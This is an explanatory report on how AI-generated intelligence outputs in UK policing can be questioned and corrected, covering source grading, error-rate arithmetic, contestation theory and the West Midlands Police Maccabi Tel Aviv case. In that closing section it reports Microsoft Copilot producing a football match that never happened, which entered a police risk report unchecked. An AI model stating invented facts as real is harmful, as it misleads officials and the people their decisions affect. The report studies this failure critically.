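# Contestability of AI-assisted criminal intelligence analysis

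## What is criminal intelligence analysis, and what does AI do in it?

Criminal intelligence analysis is the part of police work that turns scattered information about crime into advice on what to do next. An analyst might map who supplies whom in a drugs network, judge whether one offender committed a run of burglaries, or tell a chief officer which threats are growing. Analysts draw on sources such as patrol officers' notes, informants' tips, phone records, camera footage and public web pages, often with more material than any team could review.

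Police have therefore turned to AI tools that pull names out of seized messages, rank possible links between crimes, score people, flag odd patterns and summarise long files. Anything such a tool gives an analyst to work with is an intelligence output, and any output can be wrong. Contestability is the practical ability to question an output, obtain the grounds for it, and get it corrected, withdrawn or justified. How far anyone can do that depends a good deal on habits of intelligence work that predate the software.

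### From information to intelligence

*Intelligence management* (2013, updated January 2026), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, distinguishes information from intelligence. Information is data from a source such as word of mouth, surveillance or a report. Intelligence is information that has been evaluated and assessed for risk, and that police can act on. *The Dilemmas of Criminal Intelligence Analysis* (Németh and Vari, 2024) makes a similar distinction between raw and analysed information. Raw information is new, and someone still has to check its source, content, age and fit with what police already hold. Analysed information has passed those checks and is more valuable because it has been compared with existing information.

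The College of Policing's *Intelligence cycle* sets out the steps of intelligence work. A senior officer sets the force's priorities, and intelligence staff list what the force does not know about them. Officers on patrol then pass on what they notice, staff search police databases, handlers task informants, and researchers look through open sources. Whoever receives a piece of information records and grades it in an intelligence report. Staff store the report where others can find it, check that it is reliable and relevant, and link it to other material. Analysts then look for patterns and test explanations. Their findings go to people who can act on them, such as a surveillance team, another force or the tax authority. The action may be an arrest operation, a crime-reduction plan or the collection of more information. The steps do not always run in this order, and the College expects everyone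 who handles a piece of intelligence to keep reviewing it.

Intelligence differs from evidence. A party puts evidence before a court to prove a fact, and the other side can test it there. Intelligence need not meet that standard, because it is used to guide the next step. Under one of the handling conditions in the College's rules, police may act covertly on the intelligence but should not use it "in isolation as evidence, in judicial proceedings or to support arrest". An intelligence report can still surface in a prosecution years later, which is one reason the College wants an audit trail for every amendment. Much can also happen to a person on the basis of intelligence alone, including surveillance or a warning passed to another agency, without any court seeing the material.

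### How police grade a report

Source grading is the police practice of rating how reliable a source is and how well its information is known or corroborated. The current scheme in England and Wales is called 3×5×2 because it has three source grades, five information grades and two handling codes. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* explains each one.

| Part | Code | Meaning |
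|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | Reliable: competent, and accurate in the past |
| | 2 | Untested: new to the person receiving the information, or not yet substantiated |
| | 3 | Not reliable: there are reasonable grounds for doubt |
| Information | A | Known directly to the source, for example as a witness |
| | B | Known indirectly, but corroborated by separate A-graded intelligence |
| | C | Known indirectly: someone else told the source |
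| | D | Not known: there is no means of assessing it |
| | E | Suspected to be false |
| Handling | P | Lawful sharing permitted |
| | C | Lawful sharing permitted, with conditions |

For example, a woman who has never spoken to the police before might ring to report that her neighbour told her a man on their street keeps stolen motorcycles in a rented garage. She is an untested source, so she gets a 2. She has not seen the motorcycles herself, so the information gets a C. If the intelligence unit is willing to share the report with partner agencies that have a policing purpose, the handling code is P, and the full grade is 2CP.

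If the unit fears that the man could work out who called, it can choose handling code C and attach conditions from the College of Policing's *Intelligence report example (Appendix A)* (2026), the blank form that officers fill in. "Covert development" lets others combine the report with further intelligence but forbids direct action on it. "Consult originator" requires them to ask before preparing a cleaned-up version for wider sharing. A week later, a patrol officer walks past the open garage and reads two number plates that match stolen motorcycles. The officer's sighting is graded A, and it raises the neighbour's story from C to B. A second caller who had heard the story from the same neighbour would not raise its grade, because the College requires corroboration from an independent source.

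The grade describes the source and the route the information took. It cannot show whether the information is true, because a reliable witness can misread a number plate and gossip can be right. The College treats information from police officers as usually reliable and does not generally put it through the same evaluation.

AI does not fit the scheme well. A source can be a machine, such as the College's example of closed-circuit television, but it counts as reliable only if it is competent and has a good record. The scheme has no category for a link that an algorithm inferred or a paragraph that a language model wrote. To grade such an output honestly, an analyst would need to know how often the tool had been right before.

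### What AI tools give the analyst

Nobody outside the police has a complete list of the tools in use. *Fragmented Futures*, an academic mapping of police AI in England and Wales, sorts systems by function, stage of implementation and point of use, and describes many of them as opaque. In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) reports that the campaign group Liberty found over 70 tools. Statewatch considers it highly likely that others remain undocumented (*England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*). The government promised a public registry, with a first version due by autumn 2026, when it announced a national programme for police AI in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

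**Extraction from text.** Europol's *AI and policing* (2024), a guide from the European Union's police agency, describes software that extracts names and phone numbers from text messages, so people may not need to read the messages. This appeals to police because of the volume of messages they can collect. In 2020, after French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, investigators had more than 115 million conversations to work through. British police are developing similar software with the American company Palantir to analyse data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

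The analyst sees a tidy list of people and numbers. If the software missed a nickname or merged two cousins into one man, the list does not show the error. Fischer, Miller and colleagues (2022), who worked with criminal investigators, point out in *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* that name-finding software often learns from public text such as Wikipedia, and that its reliability in less common languages is open to doubt. It is presumably also less reliable with drug dealers' slang.

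Analysts have long compared offences by method, place, time and target to judge whether they form a series. A linkage tool does this at scale by reducing each crime report to a set of features, calculating how similar each pair of reports is, and listing the most similar pairs first. LATIS was built for crime linkage. Government Technology's *Government launches PoliceAI* describes new British funding for AI that links crime reports, though the stated purpose is to identify patterns in demand on the police.

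An analyst working manually chooses which aspects of an offence to compare. When the analyst uses a tool, its designer has usually made that choice already, and the analyst may see only a ranked list of offence pairs, perhaps with similarity scores. The list omits pairs below the cut-off, and the analyst cannot tell from it when two burglaries look alike mainly because the same officer wrote up both.

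Some tools give a person a score or place them in a band, as Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool did when it estimated the likelihood of reoffending. Facial recognition, a neighbouring field, provides a clear current example. Police compare a still image with stored photographs, and the software returns possible matches with a score for each. An officer cannot tell from the score alone how often the software makes mistakes, or for whom. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the policing inspectorate found that the algorithm in use was more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities, and that forces were not recording how they used it.

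**Flags for unusual patterns.** Europol gives the example of software that searches millions of financial transactions for suspicious movements of money. Such a system typically builds a statistical model of normal behaviour from past data and flags whatever departs from it. The analyst sees the flagged account and, in a good tool, the payments that triggered the flag. It is harder to find out what counted as normal and what the system did not flag. Innocent transactions, such as an inheritance or a house sale, may also be flagged because they are unusual. *Harnessing new technologies to enhance crime analysis* (2025), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), reports that participants at an expert meeting in Vienna made the general point that a correlation found by AI may open a new line of enquiry, but somebody still has to validate it.

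**Summaries by language models.** A language model generates text from patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Police forces can use one such assistant, Microsoft Copilot, under a national agreement, and the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced an online course on it. Copilot also produced a false output that passed through West Midlands Police. PoliceAI, the national programme, plans pilots in up to ten forces over 2026–27 to help officers triage and summarise digital evidence.

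In the United States, Mark43 sells BriefAI, which condenses a case into who, what, when, where and what should happen next. The company says the summary links to the source data and flags gaps instead of filling them with assumptions. Without those links, an analyst cannot tell what the model left out or whether a given sentence is based on any document. A summary can also drop the reliability grades attached to information, so that a neighbour's rumour and an officer's sighting may sound equally certain.

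The College distinguishes researchers, who find and compile material, from analysts, who alone may draw conclusions from it. The software blurs this distinction. Extracting phone numbers is researcher's work, but proposing that two crimes share an offender is an inference, so a tool that does this has begun the analysis before an analyst is involved.

### Why most flags can be wrong when the tool is good

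Experts at the Vienna meeting accepted that errors in automated work "can and will occur". How much these errors matter depends on arithmetic that many people get wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a police force holds 40,000 records, 20 of which are relevant to an investigation into a trafficking group. That is the ground truth, the independently known correct answer used to judge an output. A tool searches the records and flags those it rates as relevant. It flags 90% of the relevant records (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant ones (its false-positive rate).

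| | Relevant records | Irrelevant records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 400 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 39,580 |

The tool flags 18 of the 20 relevant records and 1% of the other 39,980, which adds about 400 false positives. The analyst receives about 418 flagged records, of which 18 are relevant. Precision, the share of flagged records that are relevant, is 18 divided by 418, or about 4%.

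Most of the tool's flags are wrong because relevant records are rare. If 2,000 of the 40,000 records were relevant, the same tool would return 1,800 right flags and 380 wrong ones, a precision of about 83%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth in the original case would still leave about 40 wrong flags beside the 18 right ones. A seller could truthfully advertise the original tool as 99% accurate because it classifies about 39,600 of the 40,000 records correctly, but a tool that flagged nothing would be even more accurate.

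In live work, analysts usually don't have the ground truth. They can estimate precision by checking the flagged records, if there is time. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the two missed records are among nearly 40,000 unflagged ones that nobody has a reason to open.

A precision of 4% might be tolerable if the analyst treats each flag as a reason to look further. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, makes this harder. For example, Big Brother Watch reports that the inspectorate found some officers treated facial recognition match scores as entirely accurate and failed to make follow-up enquiries.

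Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or accept information that fits what one already believes. Németh and Vari, drawing on the intelligence scholars Heuer and Pherson, note that it is particularly common when an analyst is considering only one hypothesis.

A tool can supply that single hypothesis, so the two biases may well reinforce each other. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025) warns analysts that knowing about a bias is not enough to remove it. It recommends structured techniques, such as listing assumptions, generating rival explanations and trying to disprove each one, but says only that they help "to some extent".

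### Secret, provisional and passed from hand to hand

Intelligence is secret, usually for good reasons. The woman who rang about the motorcycles could come to harm if the man learned of it. The College therefore tells staff to keep out of the report anything that would identify a source or reveal how close the source was to the events, and to remove any remaining clues before sharing it. The person named in the report may never learn that it exists. When staff grade a source as unreliable or a claim as probably false, they write their reasons in a separate risk assessment, which must not leave the intelligence unit, so even an analyst in another force gets the grade without the reasons. Commercial secrecy can add to this. Fischer and colleagues observe that where trade-secret protection covers an algorithm, analysts, judges and affected people all have little opportunity to challenge its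 findings.

Intelligence is also provisional. When a force files a 2CP report that motorcycles are in a man's garage, it asserts only that somebody said so. The man can prove his garage is empty without refuting that assertion, and analysts can keep using the report in combination with others that may be no stronger. People tend to treat software output as final, however. Fischer and colleagues describe a belief that algorithmic recommendations are mathematical truths and therefore beyond dispute. That belief is poorly suited to intelligence, which everyone is meant to keep under review.

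Finally, many people handle the intelligence before anyone acts on it. In the motorcycle case, these might include a call handler, the officer who grades the report, the member of staff who prepares a version for sharing, an analyst, the managers who assign resources and the patrol that knocks on the door. Each may know less about the original call than the person before. AI tools add more steps. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* covers Northumbria University research into what the team calls the "chaining" of AI systems. If one tool transcribes the call, a second extracts the names and a third writes the summary, a surname that the first tool got wrong can reach the patrol as fact, with no indication that it came from an uncertain machine transcription.

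## What does it mean to contest an intelligence output?

If a patrol is given a wrongly transcribed surname as fact, someone must be able to object and make the police act. Researchers disagree about who should raise the challenge and when. Most of their work concerns welfare payments, loans or medical diagnoses, where the person affected at least receives a decision. In intelligence work, the output may be one line in an analyst's list, and the person it concerns usually knows nothing about it.

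### Before the decision, or after it

In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient process for challenging an algorithm's use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 responses to the proposal. They identify four questions that a scheme has to settle: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable for the decision, and what kind of review follows. Most respondents pictured something like an ordinary appeal, in which a person learns of a decision, gets an explanation, asks for a review, and receives either a new decision or confirmation of the old one. The reviewer may belong to the organisation that made the decision or to an outside body such as a court or ombudsman.

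This process fails at its first step when applied to intelligence, because a man whom police have secretly linked to a burglary has no decision to appeal against.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, identifies weaknesses in the right to human intervention that modern data-protection laws provide. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions a machine makes alone or also those it influences. People may lack the information they need to use the right, and the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concludes that developers should treat contestability as a requirement at every stage of a system's life, which he calls "contestability by design". In a passage that *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes, he says users and third parties should at least be able to seek human intervention effectively. He would also involve a representative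 sample of the people concerned in the design, to prevent some errors before they affect anyone.

The uncertainty about scope matters for police. An analyst almost always handles a tool's output before anyone acts on it, so a right that applied only to fully automated decisions would cover hardly any intelligence outputs.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, begin after the decision, with a patient who doubts a diagnosis. They call a bare right to contest "empty", because it does not help the patient merely to say "I disagree". The patient needs information, which they divide into thirteen items under four headings:

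- **Data:** what types of personal data the system used, and where they came from.
- **Bias:** what data the system learned from, who labelled that data, and what tests for bias the system has undergone.
- **Performance:** how well the system performs, how its developers measured this, which inputs mattered most, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
- **Division of labour:** what the machine did, what the staff did, and who is responsible.

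A later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), lists fourteen items, though Ploug and Holm do not expect every patient to receive them all. The one duty that always applies is to tell the patient that AI advice played a part. Police often cannot do even that without damaging an investigation, so someone else would have to hold the information and use it on the person's behalf.

*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) summarises a procedure that Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose for arguing over an output. The output counts as a provisional statement. A challenger objects to it by pointing to a norm, meaning a rule or principle. The other side must then defend the statement with evidence or revise it. The challenger can object again, and the exchange continues until they agree. Henin and Le Métayer applied the procedure to a system for credit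 decisions.

In an intelligence unit, a supervisor might object that a proposed link in a burglary case relies on a single report from a neighbour when the unit's rules require two independent reports. The analyst produces a second report. If it came from the same neighbour, the supervisor objects again and the analyst withdraws the link. This procedure suits intelligence because everyone is meant to treat the output as provisional. But the two sides may never agree, because often nobody knows who committed the burglary. The unit therefore needs a rule about who decides and what happens to the link in the meantime.

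Maoro and Geierhos organise their work around a framework that Alfrink and colleagues published in 2023. It lists five features of a contestable system: safeguards that limit what the system can do by itself, controls for correcting or overriding it, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six practices, which range from anticipating harm before development starts to third-party oversight throughout the system's life. The framework is a useful checklist, but there is little evidence that it works. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues acknowledge in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers have evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

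The accounts also differ in who challenges the output. Ploug and Holm focus on patients. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, focus on professionals such as doctors, and argue that designing for contestability does more than existing laws and professional standards to keep them actively engaged with an algorithm. Maoro and Geierhos, who built a prototype for investigators, include analysts, lawyers, policymakers and "potentially affected individuals" in their definition. Police intelligence needs challenges from both analysts, who can see the output, and affected people, who know facts that the police do not.

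### Explanation, oversight, appeal and redress

An invented case helps distinguish contestability from related concepts. Over two months, somebody breaks into eight houses in one town, each time by forcing a patio door on a weekday afternoon. A linkage tool compares the series with the records of people known to the police, gives each person a similarity score between 0 and 1, and lists everyone who scores 0.75 or more. Daniel Marsh, a roofer with two old burglary convictions, scores 0.78. An analyst puts his name in a briefing, and officers start stopping his van.

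The analyst might learn from an explanation that the score depends mainly on the method of entry and on a sighting of Marsh's van near the third house. That provides grounds for a challenge but changes nothing by itself. Lyons and colleagues add that explaining how a system reached a result is different from justifying the result, and that an organisation could in theory word its explanations to discourage challenges.

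Human oversight lets the analyst or a supervisor reject the link, but they can decide whether to do so without hearing from Marsh, or can ignore any objection Marsh makes. Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that contesting a decision is more than human intervention or a general objection to the outcome.

An appeal, which is a formal request for review after a decision, is one way to contest an output, but an analyst who questions the link before the briefing is also contesting it. Redress is a remedy Marsh could receive after a successful challenge, such as compensation or a reversal of the effects. The police might delete the link but do nothing about the customers he lost when officers questioned him outside their houses.

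Computer scientists also speak of recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different result. Lyons and colleagues explain that recourse assumes the original result was correct. It may suit a loan applicant who can pay off a debt, but Marsh would gain little from learning that his score would fall if he moved to another town.

### Five challenges to one link

The Australian proposal covered challenges to an algorithm's use and output. Many respondents also wanted to include its design, its training data and the role people play in applying it. For an intelligence output, it helps to distinguish five things that someone might challenge.

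| Object | A challenge in Marsh's case | Who could raise it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | He sold the van before the third burglary | Marsh, the analyst | That the sighting is on file, with its date and source |
| Inference | Many local burglars force patio doors | The analyst, a defence lawyer with an expert | Which features drove the score, how common they are, and who else scored highly |
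| Threshold or grade | A score of 0.78 is too weak to put anyone on a list | A supervisor, an inspectorate | Error rates at different cut-offs, and who chose this one |
| Use | The link justified a records check but not repeated stops | Marsh, a supervisor, a defence lawyer | What officers did because of the link, and what else they had |
| Adoption | The police should not match people to burglaries in this way | Residents, an outside body | The tool's purpose, test results, effects on different groups, and alternatives |

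The data challenge should be the easiest, since Marsh has a dated receipt that would settle it. But Marsh does not know about the sighting, and the analyst does not know about the sale. The analyst could discover the sale by checking who owned the van on the day of the sighting. If the tool has used the same sighting elsewhere, somebody also has to trace its provenance and correct the other outputs. Marsh might instead accept that a record is accurate and object to the police using it at all. Ploug and Holm allow for this in medicine, where they base a right to contest the use of personal data on both privacy and protection from harm.

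Someone who challenges the inference accepts the data but disputes what follows from them. Suppose Marsh forced a patio door in 90% of his past burglaries. If other local burglars do so only 5% of the time, the match multiplies the odds that he committed the series by 18 (90 divided by 5). If they do so 45% of the time, the match only doubles the odds. The starting odds matter too. If he begins as one of about 5,000 people who could have done it, even the stronger match leaves the odds at roughly 280 to 1 against his having committed the series. The analyst cannot work out the strength of the match or the starting odds from a score of 0.78.

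Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate, because a lower cut-off catches more burglars but also lists more innocent people. Marsh could accept the data and the score and still object to the threshold, but he is unlikely to find out that there is one. A supervisor could ask the supplier how many people the tool would list at 0.85, and how many known offenders it would then miss. If the analyst writes the link up as an intelligence report, the supervisor can also fairly ask on what basis the analyst graded the tool as a reliable source, since the police grading scheme has no category for an algorithm's inference.

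Marsh has some basis for contesting the use of the output, because he can see officers stopping him even if he cannot see why. He may have a good case even if he is guilty, since a weak link might justify checking his records but not stopping him in public. Whoever takes up his complaint would need the information that Ploug and Holm include under division of labour, especially whether an officer weighed the evidence or simply acted on the list. A defence lawyer can also raise this point, but normally only after an arrest or charge.

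### Contesting the adoption of a system

Marsh's neighbours might believe that the tool works as its makers claim and still not want the police to have it. Correcting individual links would not address that objection. The evidence on how people argue about whether police should adopt such tools comes mainly from other areas of policing.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day UK workshop with 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. Small groups rated 13 uses of police AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, with racial bias in mind. On average, they rated three uses worse than medium: predicting who will reoffend, predicting who will become a victim, and advising whether to continue an investigation. Predicting reoffending was the only use judged unacceptable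 by every group that rated it.

Participants objected to how police would carry out some uses, and to the very idea of others. They accepted the aim of crime hotspot maps, which is to plan where to send officers, but disliked the reliance on arrest records and the focus on enforcement. Police could meet those objections with wider data and a different goal. Participants doubted that scoring people's risk of reoffending would prevent any crime, so a more accurate score would not satisfy them. They suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend. The case closest to intelligence analysis was software that classifies, analyses and summarises incident reports. One group rated it low risk and two rated it medium, and participants wanted stress tests and a way to trace the data behind each output.

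Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mainly through a police programme on racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. They say that citing their study as community support for any technology would misuse it. Most groups in their workshop would allow live facial recognition against serious crime if police dealt with bias and met other conditions. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition because a study it had commissioned found that the technology performed significantly differently for Black people. A decision to adopt a tool therefore needs to remain open to challenge once the tool is in use.

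Proof of bias may not settle the argument either. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people about an algorithm that predicts where crime will occur in Chicago. No police department was using it at the time. Its developers had found that arrests rose with crime in wealthy neighbourhoods, while in poor ones arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. Some researchers and officials saw such bias as a reason to reform how police distribute patrols. One police officer reaffirmed existing practice, saying that officers go where the data show crime. Several people from community groups rejected the tool altogether. Others gathered their own data to reveal police misconduct, or saw the problem as one of segregation and poverty and wanted help to repair communities instead.

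The study is small, and only eight interviewees had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. Ziosi and Pruss also openly oppose such tools. Still, the same split could easily arise over the burglary tool. If an audit showed that it wrongly listed too many men from one housing estate, the police might raise the cut-off while residents demanded that they scrap the tool. A complaints procedure that considers only claims of error would exclude the residents' argument.

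### The burden on the affected person

A right to contest can shift the burden of official mistakes onto the people least able to bear it. In Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, for example, the government spent four years using an automated system that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people demands for money. According to Lyons and colleagues, the law required the government to prove each debt, but the scheme in effect made recipients prove that they owed nothing. Many never contested their notices. Some won at a tribunal on grounds that pointed to faults in the whole system, but the government kept using it and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action.

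People often don't appeal even when much less is at stake. Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. *Designing for Contestation* reports that 245 of them chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. A person recorded in a police intelligence database may not know there is anything to appeal.

Lyons and colleagues reply that contestation should be the last line of defence, behind lawful design, audits and independent oversight. Respondents to the Australian proposal also wanted class actions, and wanted to let lawyers and other groups bring challenges on a person's behalf. These measures help only if somebody carries them out. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Lyons and colleagues cite, found that governments had used the existence of appeals to argue against oversight and reform.

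The objection is convincing against any scheme that relies mainly on complaints from affected people, but it is much weaker if the police have to justify an output before they act on it. In Marsh's case, the analyst would have to check who owned the van before the briefing, instead of leaving Marsh to disprove the link after the tenth stop. If the check found an out-of-date vehicle record, the unit would also look for other people the tool had linked to crimes through similar records.

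### Thousands of small inferences

A tool that compares 2,000 burglary reports has to assess about two million pairs, too many for anyone to contest individually. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, raises the same concern about human review in general, saying it could be far too much work for a team of people. One respondent to the Australian proposal asked whether a flurry of objections would hold up decision-making.

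However, most of those two million pairs will never matter to anyone. The Australian respondents supported a right to contest decisions with a significant effect on a person, though many pointed out that "significant" needed a definition. An intelligence unit could require a justification only when somebody proposes to act on a link. One successful challenge can also correct many outputs. If the tool gives patio doors too much weight, changing that weight fixes every link that depends on it. Software could do some of the reviewing, although Lyons and colleagues expect automated reviewers to face the same criticisms as the systems they check.

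The number of challenges also depends on how good the tool is. Maoro and Geierhos cite Hirsch and colleagues' argument that a poorly performing system makes contestation more work because users must constantly correct it. If a tool would draw so many well-founded challenges that an intelligence unit could not do its other work, the unit probably should not be using it.

Small inferences become more important as analysts and tools combine them. Nobody may act on Marsh's 0.78 at first, but another tool might use the link to raise a different score, and a language model might then mention both in a summary of his file. By the time somebody proposes to stop his van, the original inference is several steps back. Limiting challenges to the point of action can work only if the police record the provenance of every step, so that a challenger can trace the summary back to the sighting outside the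 third house.

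## How did a false AI output pass through West Midlands Police unchallenged?

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety group in Birmingham a written risk report that mentioned a football match which had never taken place. Someone at the force later told inspectors that the match came from Microsoft Copilot. The report dealt with public order at a football ground, not a criminal investigation, but the force used police intelligence in it to recommend how to treat a group of people. Three public bodies have since looked into how the error went unchallenged.

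The most detailed account is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a 14 January letter to the Home Secretary from the then Chief Inspector of Constabulary. His inspectors had received about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of key meetings, but he called his views preliminary. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) followed in February, after MPs had questioned the force's leaders twice and seen some evidence in confidence.

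### From the first briefing to the written report

A safety advisory group brings together the council, the police, event organisers and others to advise on safety at an event. Birmingham's group met to discuss Aston Villa's home match on 6 November 2025 against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The police had good reason to worry about the match, because in early September they had received high-confidence intelligence of tension in the area, including a call among some local communities to "arm themselves". At first they still planned for away fans to attend.

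They changed their minds after 1 October, when an officer spoke by video to Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. There was significant disorder around that match, and the force also reviewed official Dutch reports on it. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

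When British police handle large events, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each run one part of the operation, such as intelligence. On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in the briefing, apart from a colleague's mistake about how many Palestinian flags people had burned in Amsterdam.

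Two days later the group's Chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping away fans out, because the proposal had met with some challenge. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that included inaccurate statements and gave an unbalanced account of how different groups had behaved in Amsterdam. For example, the commander wrote that Maccabi fans had set fire to Palestinian flags, but inspectors could find only one report of a person trying to burn a flag.

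On 16 October, other officers gave a second oral briefing and did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. The group confirmed its advice at that meeting, and the Chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day, advising the club to cut Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero.

The advice caused a public row, and the Prime Minister called it the wrong decision. The Chair then asked the police to set out in writing the information and intelligence behind their assessment. The silver commander prepared a report for another meeting on 24 October, with much more material than officers had presented before. According to this report, Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

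### The invented match came after the advice

The advisory group gave its advice on 16 October, about a week before it received the report, so the invented match cannot have been among its reasons. It could still have affected whether the group kept to that advice. The Chair said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and had asked for information robust enough for that purpose. Neither Cooke nor the Home Affairs Committee records what the group decided on 24 October, but the fixture went ahead without Maccabi's supporters.

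Later accounts can blur this order of events. In an August update, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) describes the 24 October briefing as having "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. That could be true of a decision to keep the ban, but not of the original advice.

The Home Affairs Committee reports that some of the questionable information in the 10 October letter also came from an AI search. The Chair had this letter six days before the group confirmed its advice. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors aloud on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they settled on their recommendation. AI may therefore have contributed to the original advice, even though the invented match did not. It is hard to judge how much, because the MPs relied partly on confidential evidence and do not identify which statements in the letter came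 from AI.

### Eight errors and one direction

The match is the first of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists in the written report.

| Claim in the report of 24 October | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match; an interviewee traced it to Copilot |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match over several days | Dutch police gave a figure of 1,200, and the force's own records had about 2,000 |
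| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
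| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, plus attacks on vehicles that may have been empty |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The 5,000 figure shows how an ordinary human error can look much like an AI one. Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers to the British, they meant the number they understood had policed an Israeli national team match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure to MPs as a "professional assumption".

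Apart from the invented match, every error made the disorder look worse or Maccabi's fans more threatening. The canal claim described a victim as a group of attackers. If the errors had been random, some would probably have made the fans look less dangerous than they were. The pattern fits Cooke's main finding of confirmation bias. He found that the force expected trouble from these fans, and that this influenced what it told the advisory group and how strongly it pressed its case. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

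The force also already had some of the facts that would have corrected it. It had reviewed official Dutch reports, which recorded that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan and which supported the account of a single officer with hearing loss.

It is unclear how far Copilot contributed to this bias. Cooke links only the West Ham match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee goes further, citing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query. Neither gives the wording of that query. If somebody asked Copilot for examples of violence by Maccabi fans, the answer could easily have contained more violence than the record supports, and an officer who already believed in the threat would have had little reason to doubt it.

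### The checks that the force missed

The force had an intelligence structure to validate this sort of material, but some of the information in the written report never went through it, and the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concludes that the force therefore relied on some information it had failed to validate.

Normal source grading would at least have required somebody to identify where the West Ham match came from. Staff who had to write "Copilot" as the source might have looked the match up. They might also have recorded it as open-source research without checking it.

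Senior officers could have caught the errors too. The silver commander had approval from the force's most senior level when he repeated the inaccurate statements from the 10 October letter. Cooke thinks the force should have done more to challenge a recommendation as exceptional as banning away fans. He also criticises the decision not to declare a critical incident, a formal step that should have brought closer scrutiny of the work.

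Officers asked the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans but apparently no other foreign force, although the club had played in other countries more recently. They also consulted a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned them that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. They did not consult that community directly until after recommending the ban. The Home Affairs Committee argues that this meant they did not hear from people who might have disputed their view of the fans.

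The force did ask the UK Football Policing Unit to review its intelligence and decision-making. The unit's review is dated 21 October and the silver commander's report is dated 23 October, so the review came too early to catch the invented match.

The advisory group twice asked for the grounds of the recommendation, which is a basic part of contesting an output. The first oral briefing was broadly accurate, but the letter that followed the Chair's request for a clearer rationale was not, and the written report that followed the public row had even more errors. The Home Affairs Committee concludes that the process allowed the police to harden their evidence until it included false claims. Members of the group seem to have assumed that the police had checked their facts, although the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. When nobody checks the answers, asking for reasons can encourage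 officials to look for more material that supports their own side.

### Who contested the claims, and how long it took

Challenges from outside the force exposed the errors. On 23 November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the leaked written report. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted the force's account and cast doubt on the case for the ban. On 1 December, Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that the force had greatly exaggerated the trouble in Amsterdam.

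The force defended its intelligence when challenged. In a letter to MPs on 21 November, an assistant chief constable repeated the claim that 500 to 600 fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities. On 1 December Guildford defended the officer who had spoken to the Dutch police, and suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change their story. In the same session, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who holds the force to account, said he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, but also quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

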